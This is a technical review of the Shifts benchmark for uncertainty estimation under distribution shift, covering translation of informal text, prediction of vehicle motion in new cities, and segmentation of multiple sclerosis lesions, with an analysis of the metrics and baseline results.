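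Datasets also differ on what counts as a good translation of informal text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) examines this problem using datasets including RoCS-MT, a set of 1,922 English sentences from Reddit. Its creators rewrote the sentences in standard English before translating them into Russian and four other languages. A Russian translation that imitates the source's misspellings would follow MTNT's instructions but score lower against the references in RoCS-MT and Shifts, which were translated from corrected text. RoCS-MT could be used to test whether a result on the Shifts Reddit sentences holds for other sentences and translators.

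### Quality estimation and language models since 2021

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without using a reference translation. Researchers now use large language models for it, as in *ALOPE* (2025), and *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) addresses ambiguous language. A quality estimate with its sign reversed could serve as an uncertainty score on Shifts. But Malinin and Gales warn that a separate model trained to find errors can suffer from the same shift as the translation model.

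Work on language models has also changed how researchers estimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) combines a model's confidence in its answer with the consistency in meaning of several sampled answers, so two good translations with different wording count as agreement. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) tries to remove the effect of output length from uncertainty scores.

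Many of these papers measure quality with COMET, a neural network that scores translations, instead of word overlap. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports PRRs of 0.402 for French-English and 0.607 for German-English with one existing method. These figures can't be compared with the ones above, because they use COMET and only cover rejection rates up to 50%. The choice of measure can also change which translations count as errors. In *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), switching one language model from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, to beam search lowered BLEU from 17.4 to 15.3 and COMET from 66.6 to 62.2, but raised a third measure, AlignScore, from 77.7 to 78.4.

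Methods of detecting shift that need less computation have improved too. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) found that lightweight scores based on the density of the data often beat deep ensembles. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* trained models on the WMT'20 corpus used in Shifts, among others, and its single distilled models outperformed ensembles at detecting shift by up to about 10%.

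The four 2025 papers on uncertainty in language models all test translation on WMT14 or WMT19, not Shifts. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* includes Russian, but only for translation into English. The translation track of the 2021 competition ended without a winner. It is therefore still unknown whether the newer scores are better than the 2021 ensemble at detecting poor translations of Reddit comments. A language model tested on those comments today may already have seen the published reference translations.

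## Predicting vehicle movement in new cities

In the vehicle motion task, a model predicts where a nearby vehicle will be over the next five seconds so that a self-driving car can plan around it. Companies usually test their cars in only a few places because operating in a new one is expensive, so a model's first drive in a new city is also its first exposure to the roads and drivers there. Even a new route in a familiar place can cause a distribution shift, according to Yandex's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the competition's page for this task.

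### What a scene contains

The dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes (1,667 hours) that the Yandex fleet recorded in six cities in Russia, Israel and the United States. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues described it as the largest of its kind, ahead of one from Lyft with 1,118 hours. According to Yandex's *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*, the release contains the tracks of cars and pedestrians but no images that would show licence plates or people.

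The model uses the first five seconds of a scene to predict a vehicle's movement over the last five. It predicts 25 positions, five for each second. The input gives each vehicle's position, velocity, acceleration and heading, and each pedestrian's position and velocity. The input also includes a detailed map of the lanes, speed limits, crossings and traffic lights.

The baselines use only part of this data. The organisers drew each situation as a grid of 128 × 128 cells, each covering one square metre, with the vehicle to predict at the centre. The grid's 17 layers show only the present moment, so the baselines don't see the path a vehicle has taken. The grid extends only 64 metres each way, so a car driving straight along one of its axes at more than about 46 km/h leaves it within five seconds. Other researchers can build their own inputs from the raw tracks.

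Most scenes contain several vehicles to predict. The baselines train and test only on vehicles that the recording car observed at all 25 future moments. The test therefore excludes a vehicle that disappears behind a lorry, although a self-driving car on the road would still have to predict its movement. The training set has 5.6 million vehicles that were observed throughout, about 15 per scene.

Yandex selected the scenes from a much larger collection, favouring those in which its own prediction system made mistakes and those from places where its fleet drove less often. Errors on this dataset are therefore likely to be larger than in ordinary traffic. The selection also adds difficult scenes to the matched data, which may make it harder to distinguish from the shifted data. Yandex then removed scenes in which recorded objects accelerated impossibly or collided, because these usually indicate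 a sensor fault. This would also have removed any real collisions.

### The split between Moscow and the other cities

| Set | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | No precipitation | 388,406 |
| Development, matched | Moscow | No precipitation | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, matched | Moscow | No precipitation | 26,865 |
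| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

The canonical partition leaves out Moscow scenes with precipitation, so it can't be used to test how well a model predicts movement in bad weather in a familiar city. Weather is also a smaller part of the shift than the table suggests. Based on the published counts by city and weather, at most 2,057 of the shifted evaluation scenes, or 21%, have any precipitation. Most of the shift comes from the change of city, and two thirds of the shifted scenes are from Ann Arbor.

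Shifted scenes make up 27% of the evaluation set, but comparing the published scores for the matched, shifted and full sets shows that they contain only about 20% of the evaluated vehicles. In the development set, they contain about 12% of the vehicles. Because the overall scores average over vehicles, they mostly measure performance in dry Moscow, so the separate scores for shifted data are worth checking.

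### Measuring the error of several paths

A baseline predicts five paths for each vehicle and gives each a confidence, with the five confidences adding up to 1. For a single path, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖sₜ − sₜ*‖

Here T is the number of time steps, sₜ is the predicted position at step t, and sₜ* is the true one. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between these positions at the last step.

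There are several ways to turn five distances into one score. The minimum versions, minADE and minFDE, count only the path closest to the truth. They reward a model for covering different possibilities but ignore its confidence in each path, so a model that puts 1% on the correct path scores as well as one that puts 99% on it. The weighted versions multiply each path's error by its confidence and sum the results.

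Malinin and colleagues show that weighted ADE, the seemingly natural choice for judging confidences, has a serious flaw. Each path contributes to the sum separately, so a model minimises its expected score by predicting the same path five times, the one with the lowest expected error. They write that at a T-junction where left and right are equally likely, a model gets the best score by predicting that the car will drive straight on, where there is no road.

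In the paper's one-dimensional numerical example, the true position is near 10 or near −10 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. One model predicts both positions with a confidence of one half each, and the other puts both of its predictions at 0. The paper's figures for weighted ADE are squared distances, which the metric doesn't use. The table gives them next to recalculated values.

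| Measure | Predicts both turns | Predicts the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ADE, as published | 201.5 | 101.5 |
| Expected squared distance, recalculated | 201.0 | 101.0 |
| Expected distance, recalculated | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| cNLL, as published | 1.09 | 50.75 |
| cNLL, recalculated | 1.19 | 50.5 |

With true distances, predicting that the vehicle drives straight on is still better, but only by about 4% instead of 50%. This advantage disappears once one turn has a probability above about 52%, because predicting only that turn then gives a lower expected distance. If the odds are 60 to 40, a model that always predicts the likelier turn scores 8.5, which is better than the 10.0 for a model that gives both turns their correct confidences. Weighted ADE therefore usually rewards a model for ignoring the less likely turn, which is also dangerous because the car may plan to drive exactly where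 the other vehicle goes.

### A score based on likelihood

The organisers' answer is the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), the last measure in the table. It places a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction around every predicted position and asks how likely the true path is under the weighted mixture. After subtracting a constant so that the lowest possible value is zero, the score for one vehicle is:

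cNLL = −ln Σ cᵈ exp(−½ Σ ‖sₜᵈ − sₜ*‖²)

The outer sum is over the five paths, the inner sum is over the 25 time steps, and cᵈ is the confidence of path d. A model that predicts both turns now does far better than one that predicts a path between them, because only one predicted path has to be close to the true path for the true path to be likely under the model.

The confidences have little influence, though. If one path is exactly right and the others are far away, a confidence of 20% in the right path adds 1.6 to cNLL, and a confidence of 1% adds 4.6. An error of one metre at every step adds 12.5, and an error of ten metres adds 1,250. cNLL therefore depends mainly on the squared distance of the best path from the true one, and a few very bad predictions can dominate the average.

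For the F1 measures, a prediction is acceptable if its cNLL is at most 25. Malinin and colleagues describe this as roughly a one-metre deviation. Under the formula, a cNLL of 25 corresponds to an error of one metre in each of the two coordinates at every step, or a distance of about 1.4 metres.

### Robust Imitative Planning, step by step

Both baselines use Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), which Filos, Tigas and colleagues designed for planning the self-driving car's own path (*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, 2020). They trained several models to imitate expert drivers, then scored each candidate plan with every model, so that one model's overconfidence could not by itself lead to a dangerous plan. The Shifts organisers adapted the method to predict the paths of other vehicles.

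The method needs a model that can both generate a path and calculate how likely any given path is. In both baselines, the probability of a path is a product over its time steps:

q(y | x) = Π N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ)

Here x is the scene, y is the path, and N is a normal distribution whose mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ depend on the scene and the earlier positions. The two baselines differ in the network that produces these values. Behavioural cloning (BC) processes the grid with an image network and generates the path with a simple recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The deep imitative model (DIM) generates the path with an autoregressive flow, which turns random noise into a path one step at a time.

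For an ensemble of K networks, the procedure has six steps:

1. Each network generates ten paths for the vehicle, which gives 10K in total.
2. Every network calculates the log-likelihood of every path, including those from the other networks. Five networks produce 50 paths and 250 scores.
3. The scores for each path are combined into one. "Model averaging" takes their mean, and "lower quartile" takes the mean minus the standard deviation.
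4. The five paths with the highest combined scores become the prediction.
5. The scores of these five paths are combined in the same way, and the result with its sign reversed is the uncertainty score for the vehicle.
6. A softmax function turns the five scores into confidences that add up to 1.

The choice in step 3 can change which paths are kept. Suppose two networks give one path log-likelihoods of −20 and −22, and another path −10 and −30. The second path has the higher mean, −20 against −21. But the lower-quartile rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which gives −22 for the first path and −30 for the second. The rule therefore ranks the first path higher, because the networks agree more closely on it.

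The order of steps 5 and 6 matters for anyone writing their own code. The 2021 paper uses the same symbol for the scores before and after the softmax, but the five confidences after the softmax add up to 1 and so always average 0.2. An uncertainty score calculated from them by model averaging would be the same for every vehicle. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022), which builds on both baselines, describes its scores as log-likelihoods.

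With a single network, the uncertainty score mainly reflects how spread out the network's predictions are, which is data uncertainty. With more networks, the score also reflects some of the disagreement between them, because a path that has a low likelihood under one network gets a lower average. But the selection keeps only the five paths with the highest averages, which hides part of the disagreement. Filos and colleagues instead used the variance of a plan's log-likelihood across networks to detect unfamiliar scenes. Model averaging discards that variance.

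### Results on the evaluation set

The table covers matched and shifted data together. All rows use model averaging except the ensemble of dropout networks, which uses the lower-quartile rule. Lower is better for the first four measures. R-AUC is calculated from cNLL.

| Model | Networks | minADE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) | cNLL | R-AUC | F1 at 95% retention | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
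| BC | 1 | 0.880 | 1.164 | 67.93 | 12.91 | 88.4% | 52.8% |
| BC | 3 | 0.838 | 1.104 | 62.87 | 10.73 | 89.7% | 51.3% |
| BC | 5 | 0.824 | 1.082 | 65.20 | 10.57 | 89.7% | 52.1% |
| BC with dropout | 1 | 0.857 | 1.184 | 62.52 | 10.22 | 89.0% | 53.7% |
| BC with dropout | 3 | 0.795 | 1.082 | 60.49 | 9.39 | 90.0% | 53.9% |
| DIM | 1 | 0.796 | 1.618 | 55.60 | 14.32 | 86.3% | 51.8% |
| DIM | 3 | 0.763 | 1.502 | 54.49 | 14.42 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
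| DIM | 5 | 0.766 | 1.490 | 56.73 | 15.16 | 88.9% | 50.9% |

An ensemble of three BC networks with dropout has the best R-AUC, 9.39, the lowest of 24 published combinations of network, ensemble size, dropout and scoring rule. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results usually overstates its performance, but this one was also best on the development set, so a team would have chosen it without seeing the evaluation results. The weather and translation results include a spread over repeated runs, but these scores do not, so small differences are hard to interpret.

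DIM makes better predictions than BC by minADE and cNLL, but BC has the better (lower) R-AUC. A single DIM network has an 18% lower cNLL than a single BC network but an 11% higher R-AUC. Malinin and colleagues conclude that BC's uncertainty scores are more informative. The earlier comparison with random ranking supports this, since ranking by uncertainty reduces R-AUC by 62% for a single BC network and by 48% for a single DIM network.

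They also suggest why DIM does well on minADE and badly on weighted ADE. If its predicted paths vary more, one of them is more likely to be close to the true path at a junction, but on a straight road it may generate needlessly complicated paths. That could also explain its weaker uncertainty scores, because when a model's predictions vary on easy roads as well as hard ones, their spread is a weaker sign of which roads are hard.

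Prediction error rises less in the development set's new cities (Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin) than in the evaluation set's (Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor), so a team that tested only on the development set would have overestimated its model's robustness. For a single BC network, minADE is 0.14 metres higher on shifted than on matched data in the development set, and 0.26 metres higher in the evaluation set. For DIM, the gap grows from 0.07 to 0.18 metres.

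### Why a larger ensemble can do worse

Five BC networks have an 18% lower R-AUC than one, but for DIM, R-AUC rises with the size of the ensemble. This is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because R-AUC also gets steadily worse from one to three to five DIM networks with dropout, and under both scoring rules. The increase is larger on shifted data (from 20.83 to 22.68), where an ensemble should help most, than on matched data (from 12.81 to 13.37).

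The result depends heavily on the error measure. When Malinin and colleagues calculated R-AUC from weighted ADE instead of cNLL, an ensemble of five DIM networks reduced it by about 10%, from 0.458 to 0.411. The ensemble also improved minADE and F1 at 95% retention. It thus made most predictions better, and the damage is probably confined to a few very large errors, which cNLL squares. Squaring the distance may be too severe for this purpose, since a prediction 20 metres off is not obviously four times as dangerous as one 10 metres off.

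Filos and colleagues likewise found that ensembles reduced displacement error. On driving data from Boston, the average error of the top plan was 3.64 metres for a single deep imitative model and 3.39 metres for an ensemble that averaged its models' scores.

The large errors may come from how paths are selected. A single network generates ten paths and keeps five, while an ensemble of five networks generates 50 and still keeps five. The five highest-scoring paths from the ensemble may all follow the most likely route, leaving no path for a less likely turn. That would fit the cNLL results, where ensembles of three networks do better than ensembles of five for both BC and DIM. One could test this by generating 50 paths from a single network and keeping the best five. If cNLL worsened in the same way, the cause would be the selection and not the ensemble.

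### F1-AUC improves in the harder cities

The vehicle results include a clear example of the F1-AUC problem described earlier. The table compares a single BC network's results on matched and shifted evaluation data.

| Measure | Dry Moscow | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| cNLL | 60.20 | 98.82 |
| R-AUC | 11.17 | 20.84 |
| F1 at 95% retention | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| F1-AUC | 64.9% | 65.5% |

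The first three measures are clearly worse in the new cities, but F1-AUC is slightly better. The same reversal occurs in all 24 published combinations, so it is not due to chance.

Based on the F1 scores at 95% retention, an estimated 76% to 84% of predictions are acceptable in Moscow and 71% to 78% in the new cities, depending on how good the ranking is. Both ranges are well above 56%. Beyond that point, F1-AUC falls as a perfectly ranked model makes more acceptable predictions. For example, with perfect ranking, a drop from 80% to 75% acceptable would raise F1-AUC from 0.679 to 0.692. A reader who had only the F1-AUC scores would conclude that the model worked better in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor than in Moscow, where it was trained.

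### Why the uncertainty scores miss the new cities

None of the 24 combinations has a ROC-AUC above 54.5% on the evaluation set, where chance is 50%. Some are below chance on the development set, which means their uncertainty scores tended to be slightly lower in the new cities than in Moscow. Malinin and colleagues attribute the low ROC-AUCs to high data uncertainty in all the scenes. If it is unclear in every city whether a car will turn or brake, a score that measures this ambiguity will be high everywhere.

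The published scores fit that explanation. About 71% of the single BC network's total cNLL on the evaluation set comes from dry Moscow, so most of its error occurs outside the new cities. By the estimates above, the share of unacceptable predictions is only five or six percentage points higher in the new cities. An uncertainty score that identified every unacceptable prediction but contained no other information would therefore have a ROC-AUC of only about 53%, almost exactly what the single BC network achieves. A score can thus find errors well and still have a ROC-AUC near chance.

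In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) could still detect the shift on the same data, with a ROC-AUC of 71.0%, using a score that doesn't depend on the predicted future. They took an existing prediction network, froze the part that reads the scene, and trained a new part to forecast the second half of a vehicle's recorded past from the first half. The car already has the recording of the second half, so it can calculate the forecast's error while driving. The score is the size of the error's gradient at the last layer of the new part, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the vehicle's actual movement.

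Using the same network's forecasting error as the score gave a ROC-AUC of only 51.0%. The errors of two other networks, trained to reconstruct the recorded path or fill in missing pieces of it, did no better. Vehicles in the new cities are therefore apparently about as predictable over a few seconds as vehicles in Moscow, which supports the first half of the organisers' explanation. Because of data uncertainty, scores that measure how predictable the traffic is don't reveal the shift, but the network still contains some information about the new city.

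How well the gradient score detects the shift depends on where in the network one measures the gradient. Its ROC-AUC was 60.2% at the output of the scene-reading part and 58.7% over all parameters. On a second driving dataset, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues created a shift by removing certain manoeuvres from the training data. The unfamiliar cases there often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, so a detector that flags large gradients would have missed them. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The score did better in a driving simulator, where it separated collisions from safe driving one second before impact with a ROC-AUC of 95.8% to 99.9% across three driving tasks. On Shifts, however, they report only how well the score detects the shift, so it is unknown whether it would also identify bad predictions there.

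Disagreement between networks is another natural candidate for detecting shift, since it detected unfamiliar weather well. The organisers did not publish results for the variance score of Filos and colleagues on this dataset. The lower-quartile rule includes the standard deviation across networks, and for ordinary ensembles of five it detected shift about as well as model averaging (51.4% against 52.1% for BC, and 51.2% against 50.9% for DIM). But the rule combines the standard deviation with the mean, which may obscure its effect, so the variance alone is still worth testing.

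### Separate scores for errors and unfamiliar scenes

If errors and unfamiliar cities are so weakly related in these data, one score can hardly indicate both. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, therefore added two small modules to a single prediction network. One learns the network's usual internal descriptions of scenes in the training data and gives unusual ones a high score. The other learns to predict the size of the network's error. They report improvements over earlier work on Shifts of 2.8% in detecting shift and 10.1% in estimating uncertainty, without the extra computation of an ensemble. De Vita and colleagues list the first module's ROC-AUC as 56.8%.

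A competition entry, *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (2021), also used a separate network for uncertainty. Kose and colleagues instead added a term to the prediction network's training loss to penalise confident predictions with large errors and uncertain predictions with small ones. On the two Shifts baselines, this raised the correlation between uncertainty and error by 17% and 19%, and reduced average displacement error by 1.7% and 4.7%.

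These methods learn about errors from the training set, which only covers driving in Moscow in dry weather. They can learn that vehicle movement is hard to predict at busy junctions, and that should carry over to Tel Aviv. But they have no examples of errors caused by unfamiliar roads or driving habits, so a car in a new city would still need another way to recognise those errors.

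## Outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord, leaving patches called lesions. About 2.8 million people had the disease in 2020. Doctors look for lesions on magnetic resonance scans to diagnose the disease and follow its course. Outlining every lesion by hand takes a long time, and two experts rarely draw the same outline, so researchers train models to outline them.

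A scan is a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. In the Shifts data each voxel is one millimetre wide, so 1,000 voxels make up one millilitre of tissue. The model receives a FLAIR image, on which lesions look bright, and a T1 image of the same brain, taken with different scanner settings. It labels every voxel as lesion or not lesion and gives each label an uncertainty score.

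### Scans from six centres

Malinin and colleagues combined three public datasets (MSSEG-1, ISBI and PubMRI) with a private one from Lausanne, which they keep as a hidden test set to protect the patients' privacy. They removed noise and the skull from every image, corrected uneven brightness and converted the scans to the same voxel size, so the remaining differences between centres are those that standard processing does not remove.

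| Centre | Source | Scanner | Slice thickness | Annotators | Training | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | MSSEG-1 | Siemens Verio | 1.10 mm | 7 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Bordeaux | MSSEG-1 | GE Discovery | 0.90 mm | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Lyon | MSSEG-1 | Siemens Aera, Philips Ingenia | 1.25 and 0.70 mm | 7 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| Best | ISBI | Philips Medical | 2.20 mm | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
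| Ljubljana (shifted) | PubMRI | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 0.80 mm | 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Lausanne (shifted) | Private | Siemens Magnetom Trio | 1.20 mm | 2 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The last three columns give the number of scans, not patients. Some patients had several scans, and the organisers kept each patient's scans in the same set, so the 33 training scans may come from fewer than 33 people.

The centres also had different guidelines for annotators, so part of the fall in a model's score at a new centre may come from a different convention about where a lesion ends, which the model had no chance to learn. The patients also differ in lesion volume. *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales* (Molchanova, Raina and colleagues, 2023) reports a median per scan of 12.5 ml in the training set, 7.2 ml in the matched evaluation set and 2.7 ml in the two shifted centres together.

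With so few scans, even simple choices become unreliable. A network gives each voxel a probability of being lesion, and the voxel counts as lesion if that probability is above a chosen threshold. Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble only on scans from Rennes and chose its threshold on the development scans from Rennes, of which the canonical partition has two. On test scans from the same hospital, the ensemble scored 50.5 out of 100 for overlap with the experts' outlines. It would have scored 65.1 with the best threshold for those test scans.

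### How the organisers chose the shifted centres

To choose the split, the organisers left out one public centre at a time, trained an ensemble of five networks on the rest, and tested it on that centre. The table gives the overlap scores.

| Centre left out | Centres used in training | Centre left out | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | 68.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Bordeaux | 66.3 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
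| Lyon | 65.2 | 70.7 | 64.5 |
| Best | 66.7 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Ljubljana | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 |

Ljubljana became the shifted development set because it had the largest drop in performance. Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon had no drop, but all three come from the same source dataset, so leaving one out is a mild test. The benchmark therefore gives a better idea of how badly a model can do at an unfamiliar hospital than of how well it usually does.

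Ambiguous scans are unlikely to explain the drop in Ljubljana. The experts there agreed with each other more than those in the other public datasets, with an average overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for MSSEG-1 and 0.63 for ISBI.

In the last column, every ensemble trained with the Ljubljana scans did at least four points better in Lausanne than the one trained without them. Both hospitals used a Siemens Magnetom Trio scanner, which may explain the gain, though the extra training scans may also have helped. A team that tunes its model on the Ljubljana scans may therefore gain more in Lausanne than it would at an unrelated hospital.

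### Why the Dice score favours patients with more lesions

The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of lesion voxels the model found, FP the number of healthy voxels it marked as lesion, and FN the number of lesion voxels it missed. A perfect outline scores 1. The score is biased towards patients with more lesion tissue, because the same number of false positives lowers it less when there are many lesion voxels.

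The normalised Dice score (nDSC) multiplies the false alarms by a factor κ that differs between patients:

nDSC = 2TP / (2TP + κFP + FN), with κ = h(1/r − 1)

In this formula, h is the patient's ratio of lesion to non-lesion voxels, and r is a reference value of 0.001, roughly the average share of lesion voxels in a scan. The factor is 1 when the share of lesion voxels in the patient's scan is exactly 0.001, higher when the share is larger and lower when it is smaller.

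In an invented example, two scans have ten million voxels each. In each scan, the model finds 70% of the lesion voxels and wrongly marks 2,000 healthy ones.

| | Patient with 20 ml of lesions | Patient with 2 ml of lesions |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| FN | 6,000 | 600 |
| FP | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dice | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| κ | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| nDSC | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The model found the same share of the lesions in both patients and made the same number of false alarms, but its Dice score is much lower for the second patient. Its nDSC is the same for both.

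The correction assumes that false alarms depend on the amount of healthy tissue. If most of them lie along the edges of real lesions, they increase with the amount of lesion tissue, and κ penalises patients with many lesions too heavily. The correction works well on the matched evaluation scans, where the baseline network's correlation between score and lesion volume fell from 0.44 to −0.10. The correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.18 in Lausanne, but only from 0.57 to 0.46 in Ljubljana, so comparisons between Ljubljana patients still partly reflect lesion volume.

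Anyone coding nDSC should check two details. The 2022 paper calls it a geometric mean of precision and recall, but the formula above, which Molchanova and colleagues give, is a harmonic mean. The reference value of 0.1% also appears to be a fraction of the whole image, including the empty space around the head, because 7.2 ml of lesions would be 0.6% of a brain of about 1.3 litres.

### The retention curve over voxels

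The retention curve works as in the other tasks, except that the model hands over individual voxels of a scan instead of whole predictions. The plotted error is 100 − nDSC, recalculated for the whole scan after each handover. The resulting R-AUC is averaged over all patients.

The Shifts Challenge scores only foreground voxels, and the organisers supply a mask for them. Including the empty voxels would make R-AUC look much better without any change to the model, because they are easy to label and all the errors would fall into a smaller share of the curve.

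Even inside the brain, nearly all voxels are easy to classify. The first patient in the example has 8,000 wrong voxels out of 1.3 million, about 0.6%. With a perfect ranking, the expert could correct every error by relabelling only those voxels. R-AUC can therefore come close to zero, and most uncertainty scores easily beat a random order. Molchanova and colleagues calculated the same area with ordinary Dice for the benchmark's UNET ensemble on the two shifted centres. It was 23.8 for random scores, 3.0 for entropy and 0.1 for a perfect ranking.

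Handing over 5% of voxels to a person, the limit the organisers set for the earlier tasks, would be unrealistic here. The person would have to relabel 65,000 voxels, about nine times the typical lesion volume in the matched evaluation scans.

### The baselines on matched and shifted scans

Malinin and colleagues tested two network designs. UNET uses only convolutions, which combine each voxel with its neighbours. UNETR replaces the first half of the network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the image. Both process the scan in blocks of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels. Malinin and colleagues centred each training block on a lesion voxel and, at test time, averaged the results where blocks overlapped.

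Each ensemble has five networks. The single UNET with dropout used dropout only in training, while Monte Carlo dropout also uses it during prediction. The table gives nDSC (higher is better) followed by R-AUC (lower is better).

| Model | Development, matched | Ljubljana | Evaluation, matched | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNET, single | 68.5 / 2.51 | 49.3 / 7.84 | 67.6 / 2.77 | 55.8 / 9.87 |
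| UNET with dropout, single | 59.7 / 2.62 | 48.4 / 8.76 | 63.9 / 2.66 | 54.4 / 9.71 |
| UNETR, single | 71.2 / 1.89 | 51.6 / 6.17 | 69.3 / 1.95 | 56.8 / 6.47 |
| UNET, ensemble | 69.7 / 1.17 | 50.9 / 4.66 | 68.9 / 1.76 | 57.5 / 7.40 |
| UNET, Monte Carlo dropout | 60.7 / 1.92 | 44.7 / 6.77 | 61.8 / 2.52 | 50.1 / 7.89 |
| UNETR, ensemble | 72.5 / 0.34 | 53.5 / 1.52 | 71.4 / 0.63 | 59.5 / 2.88 |

Every model does worse at both shifted centres. UNETR is slightly more accurate than UNET, but its accuracy drops just as much from matched to shifted data. In Lausanne, the single UNET and UNETR networks are only one point apart, while UNETR's score has a standard deviation of 2.6 points across training runs.

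Malinin and colleagues conclude that transformers are promising for medical images even with little data. The later results of Molchanova and colleagues weaken that conclusion. They trained nnU-Net, a convolutional design that sets many of its own training options, on the same 33 scans. An ensemble of five reached an nDSC of 74.1 on the matched evaluation scans, compared with 71.4 for the UNETR ensemble. On the two shifted centres combined it reached 60.3, while the UNETR scores average 58.0 when weighted by the number of scans. (Molchanova and colleagues also deleted predicted lesions smaller than ten voxels, which may account for part of the difference.)

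The UNETR ensemble has by far the best R-AUC. In Lausanne, its R-AUC was 55% lower than a single UNETR's, while the UNET ensemble's was only 25% lower than a single UNET's. The ensembles use reverse mutual information instead of entropy, but this probably explains little of the improvement. In *Novel Structural-Scale Uncertainty Measures and Error Retention Curves*, Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022) compared six uncertainty measures for a UNET ensemble on the matched evaluation scans and Ljubljana. All six performed similarly, and entropy did slightly better than reverse mutual information.

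Monte Carlo dropout shows that R-AUC can be good even when accuracy is poor. On the Lausanne data, it lowered nDSC from 54.4 to 50.1 but improved R-AUC from 9.71 to 7.89, close to the UNET ensemble's 7.40. Malinin and colleagues take this as evidence that a less accurate model can still compete if its uncertainty scores are informative. But those scores only help if someone corrects the uncertain voxels. A hospital that used the outlines without correction would get an nDSC of 50.1 instead of 57.5.

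### What voxel uncertainty leaves out

A doctor counting lesions needs to know whether each one is real. A few large lesions can make up most of the volume, so a model can get a high voxel-level score by outlining them well and still miss many small ones or mark some that aren't there. The UNETR ensemble had a voxel-level score (nDSC) of 71.4 on matched scans, but its F1 score for finding whole lesions was only 35.6% on those scans and 18.9% on scans from Lausanne.

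The F1 score also depends on what counts as finding a lesion. Malinin and colleagues required an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, where IoU is the volume two outlines share divided by the total volume they cover. Molchanova and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.25, and the UNET ensemble scored 48.7% on the matched scans instead of 27.7%.

Voxel uncertainty is highest at the edges of lesions, as an example scan on the organisers' competition page, Shifts' *Track 1*, illustrates. Experts also disagree most there, so an uncertain edge is normal even around an obvious lesion. Small lesions are nearly all edge. In a cube of 27 voxels, 96% lie on the surface, compared with 49% in a cube of 1,000. A small real lesion may therefore look as uncertain as a small false one, and the doctor would have to tell them apart using a map of more than a million values.

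### Uncertainty about a whole lesion

One solution is to average the uncertainty of all the voxels in a predicted lesion. Molchanova and colleagues instead compare the outlines drawn by the members of an ensemble. If L is a lesion in the ensemble's combined prediction and Lₘ is the best-matching lesion from member m, then for M members:

Lesion structural uncertainty = 1 − (1/M) Σ IoU(L, Lₘ)

Suppose three of five members outline nearly the same lesion, each with an IoU of 0.8, and the other two find nothing there. The average IoU is 0.48, so the uncertainty is 0.52. If all five had found the lesion with the same overlap, the uncertainty would be 0.20. The score rises much more when members disagree about whether a lesion exists than when they disagree about its exact edge.

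The 2022 study tested an early version of this measure on 58 Shifts scans, 33 matched and 25 from Ljubljana. The researchers removed false lesions in order of uncertainty and calculated the area under the resulting F1 curve. The area was 42.65 for the new measure, 42.60 for average voxel entropy, 41.13 for random scores and 43.22 for a perfect ranking. The new measure's improvement over entropy was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but too small to matter much to a doctor.

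Missed lesions partly explain why these values are so close. A lesion that the model never outlined has no uncertainty score, so no ranking can correct it. The 2023 study therefore replaced F1 with precision, the share of predicted lesions that are real.

That study covers 444 scans, listed as patients in its abstract. Forty were used for training and validation, and 110 come from people whose white matter damage was caused by blood vessel disease, not multiple sclerosis. The rest are the 132 evaluation and Ljubljana scans from Shifts and 162 scans from a hospital in Basel. Molchanova and colleagues tested ensembles of five UNETs and five nnU-Nets. The table shows how well each measure finds false lesions, on a scale from 0% for a random ranking to 100% for a perfect one, calculated from the published areas.

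| Test scans | Network | Lesion structural uncertainty | Average voxel entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, matched (33) | UNET | 64% | 60% |
| | nnU-Net | 54% | 57% |
| Shifts, shifted (99) | UNET | 70% | 64% |
| | nnU-Net | 57% | 59% |
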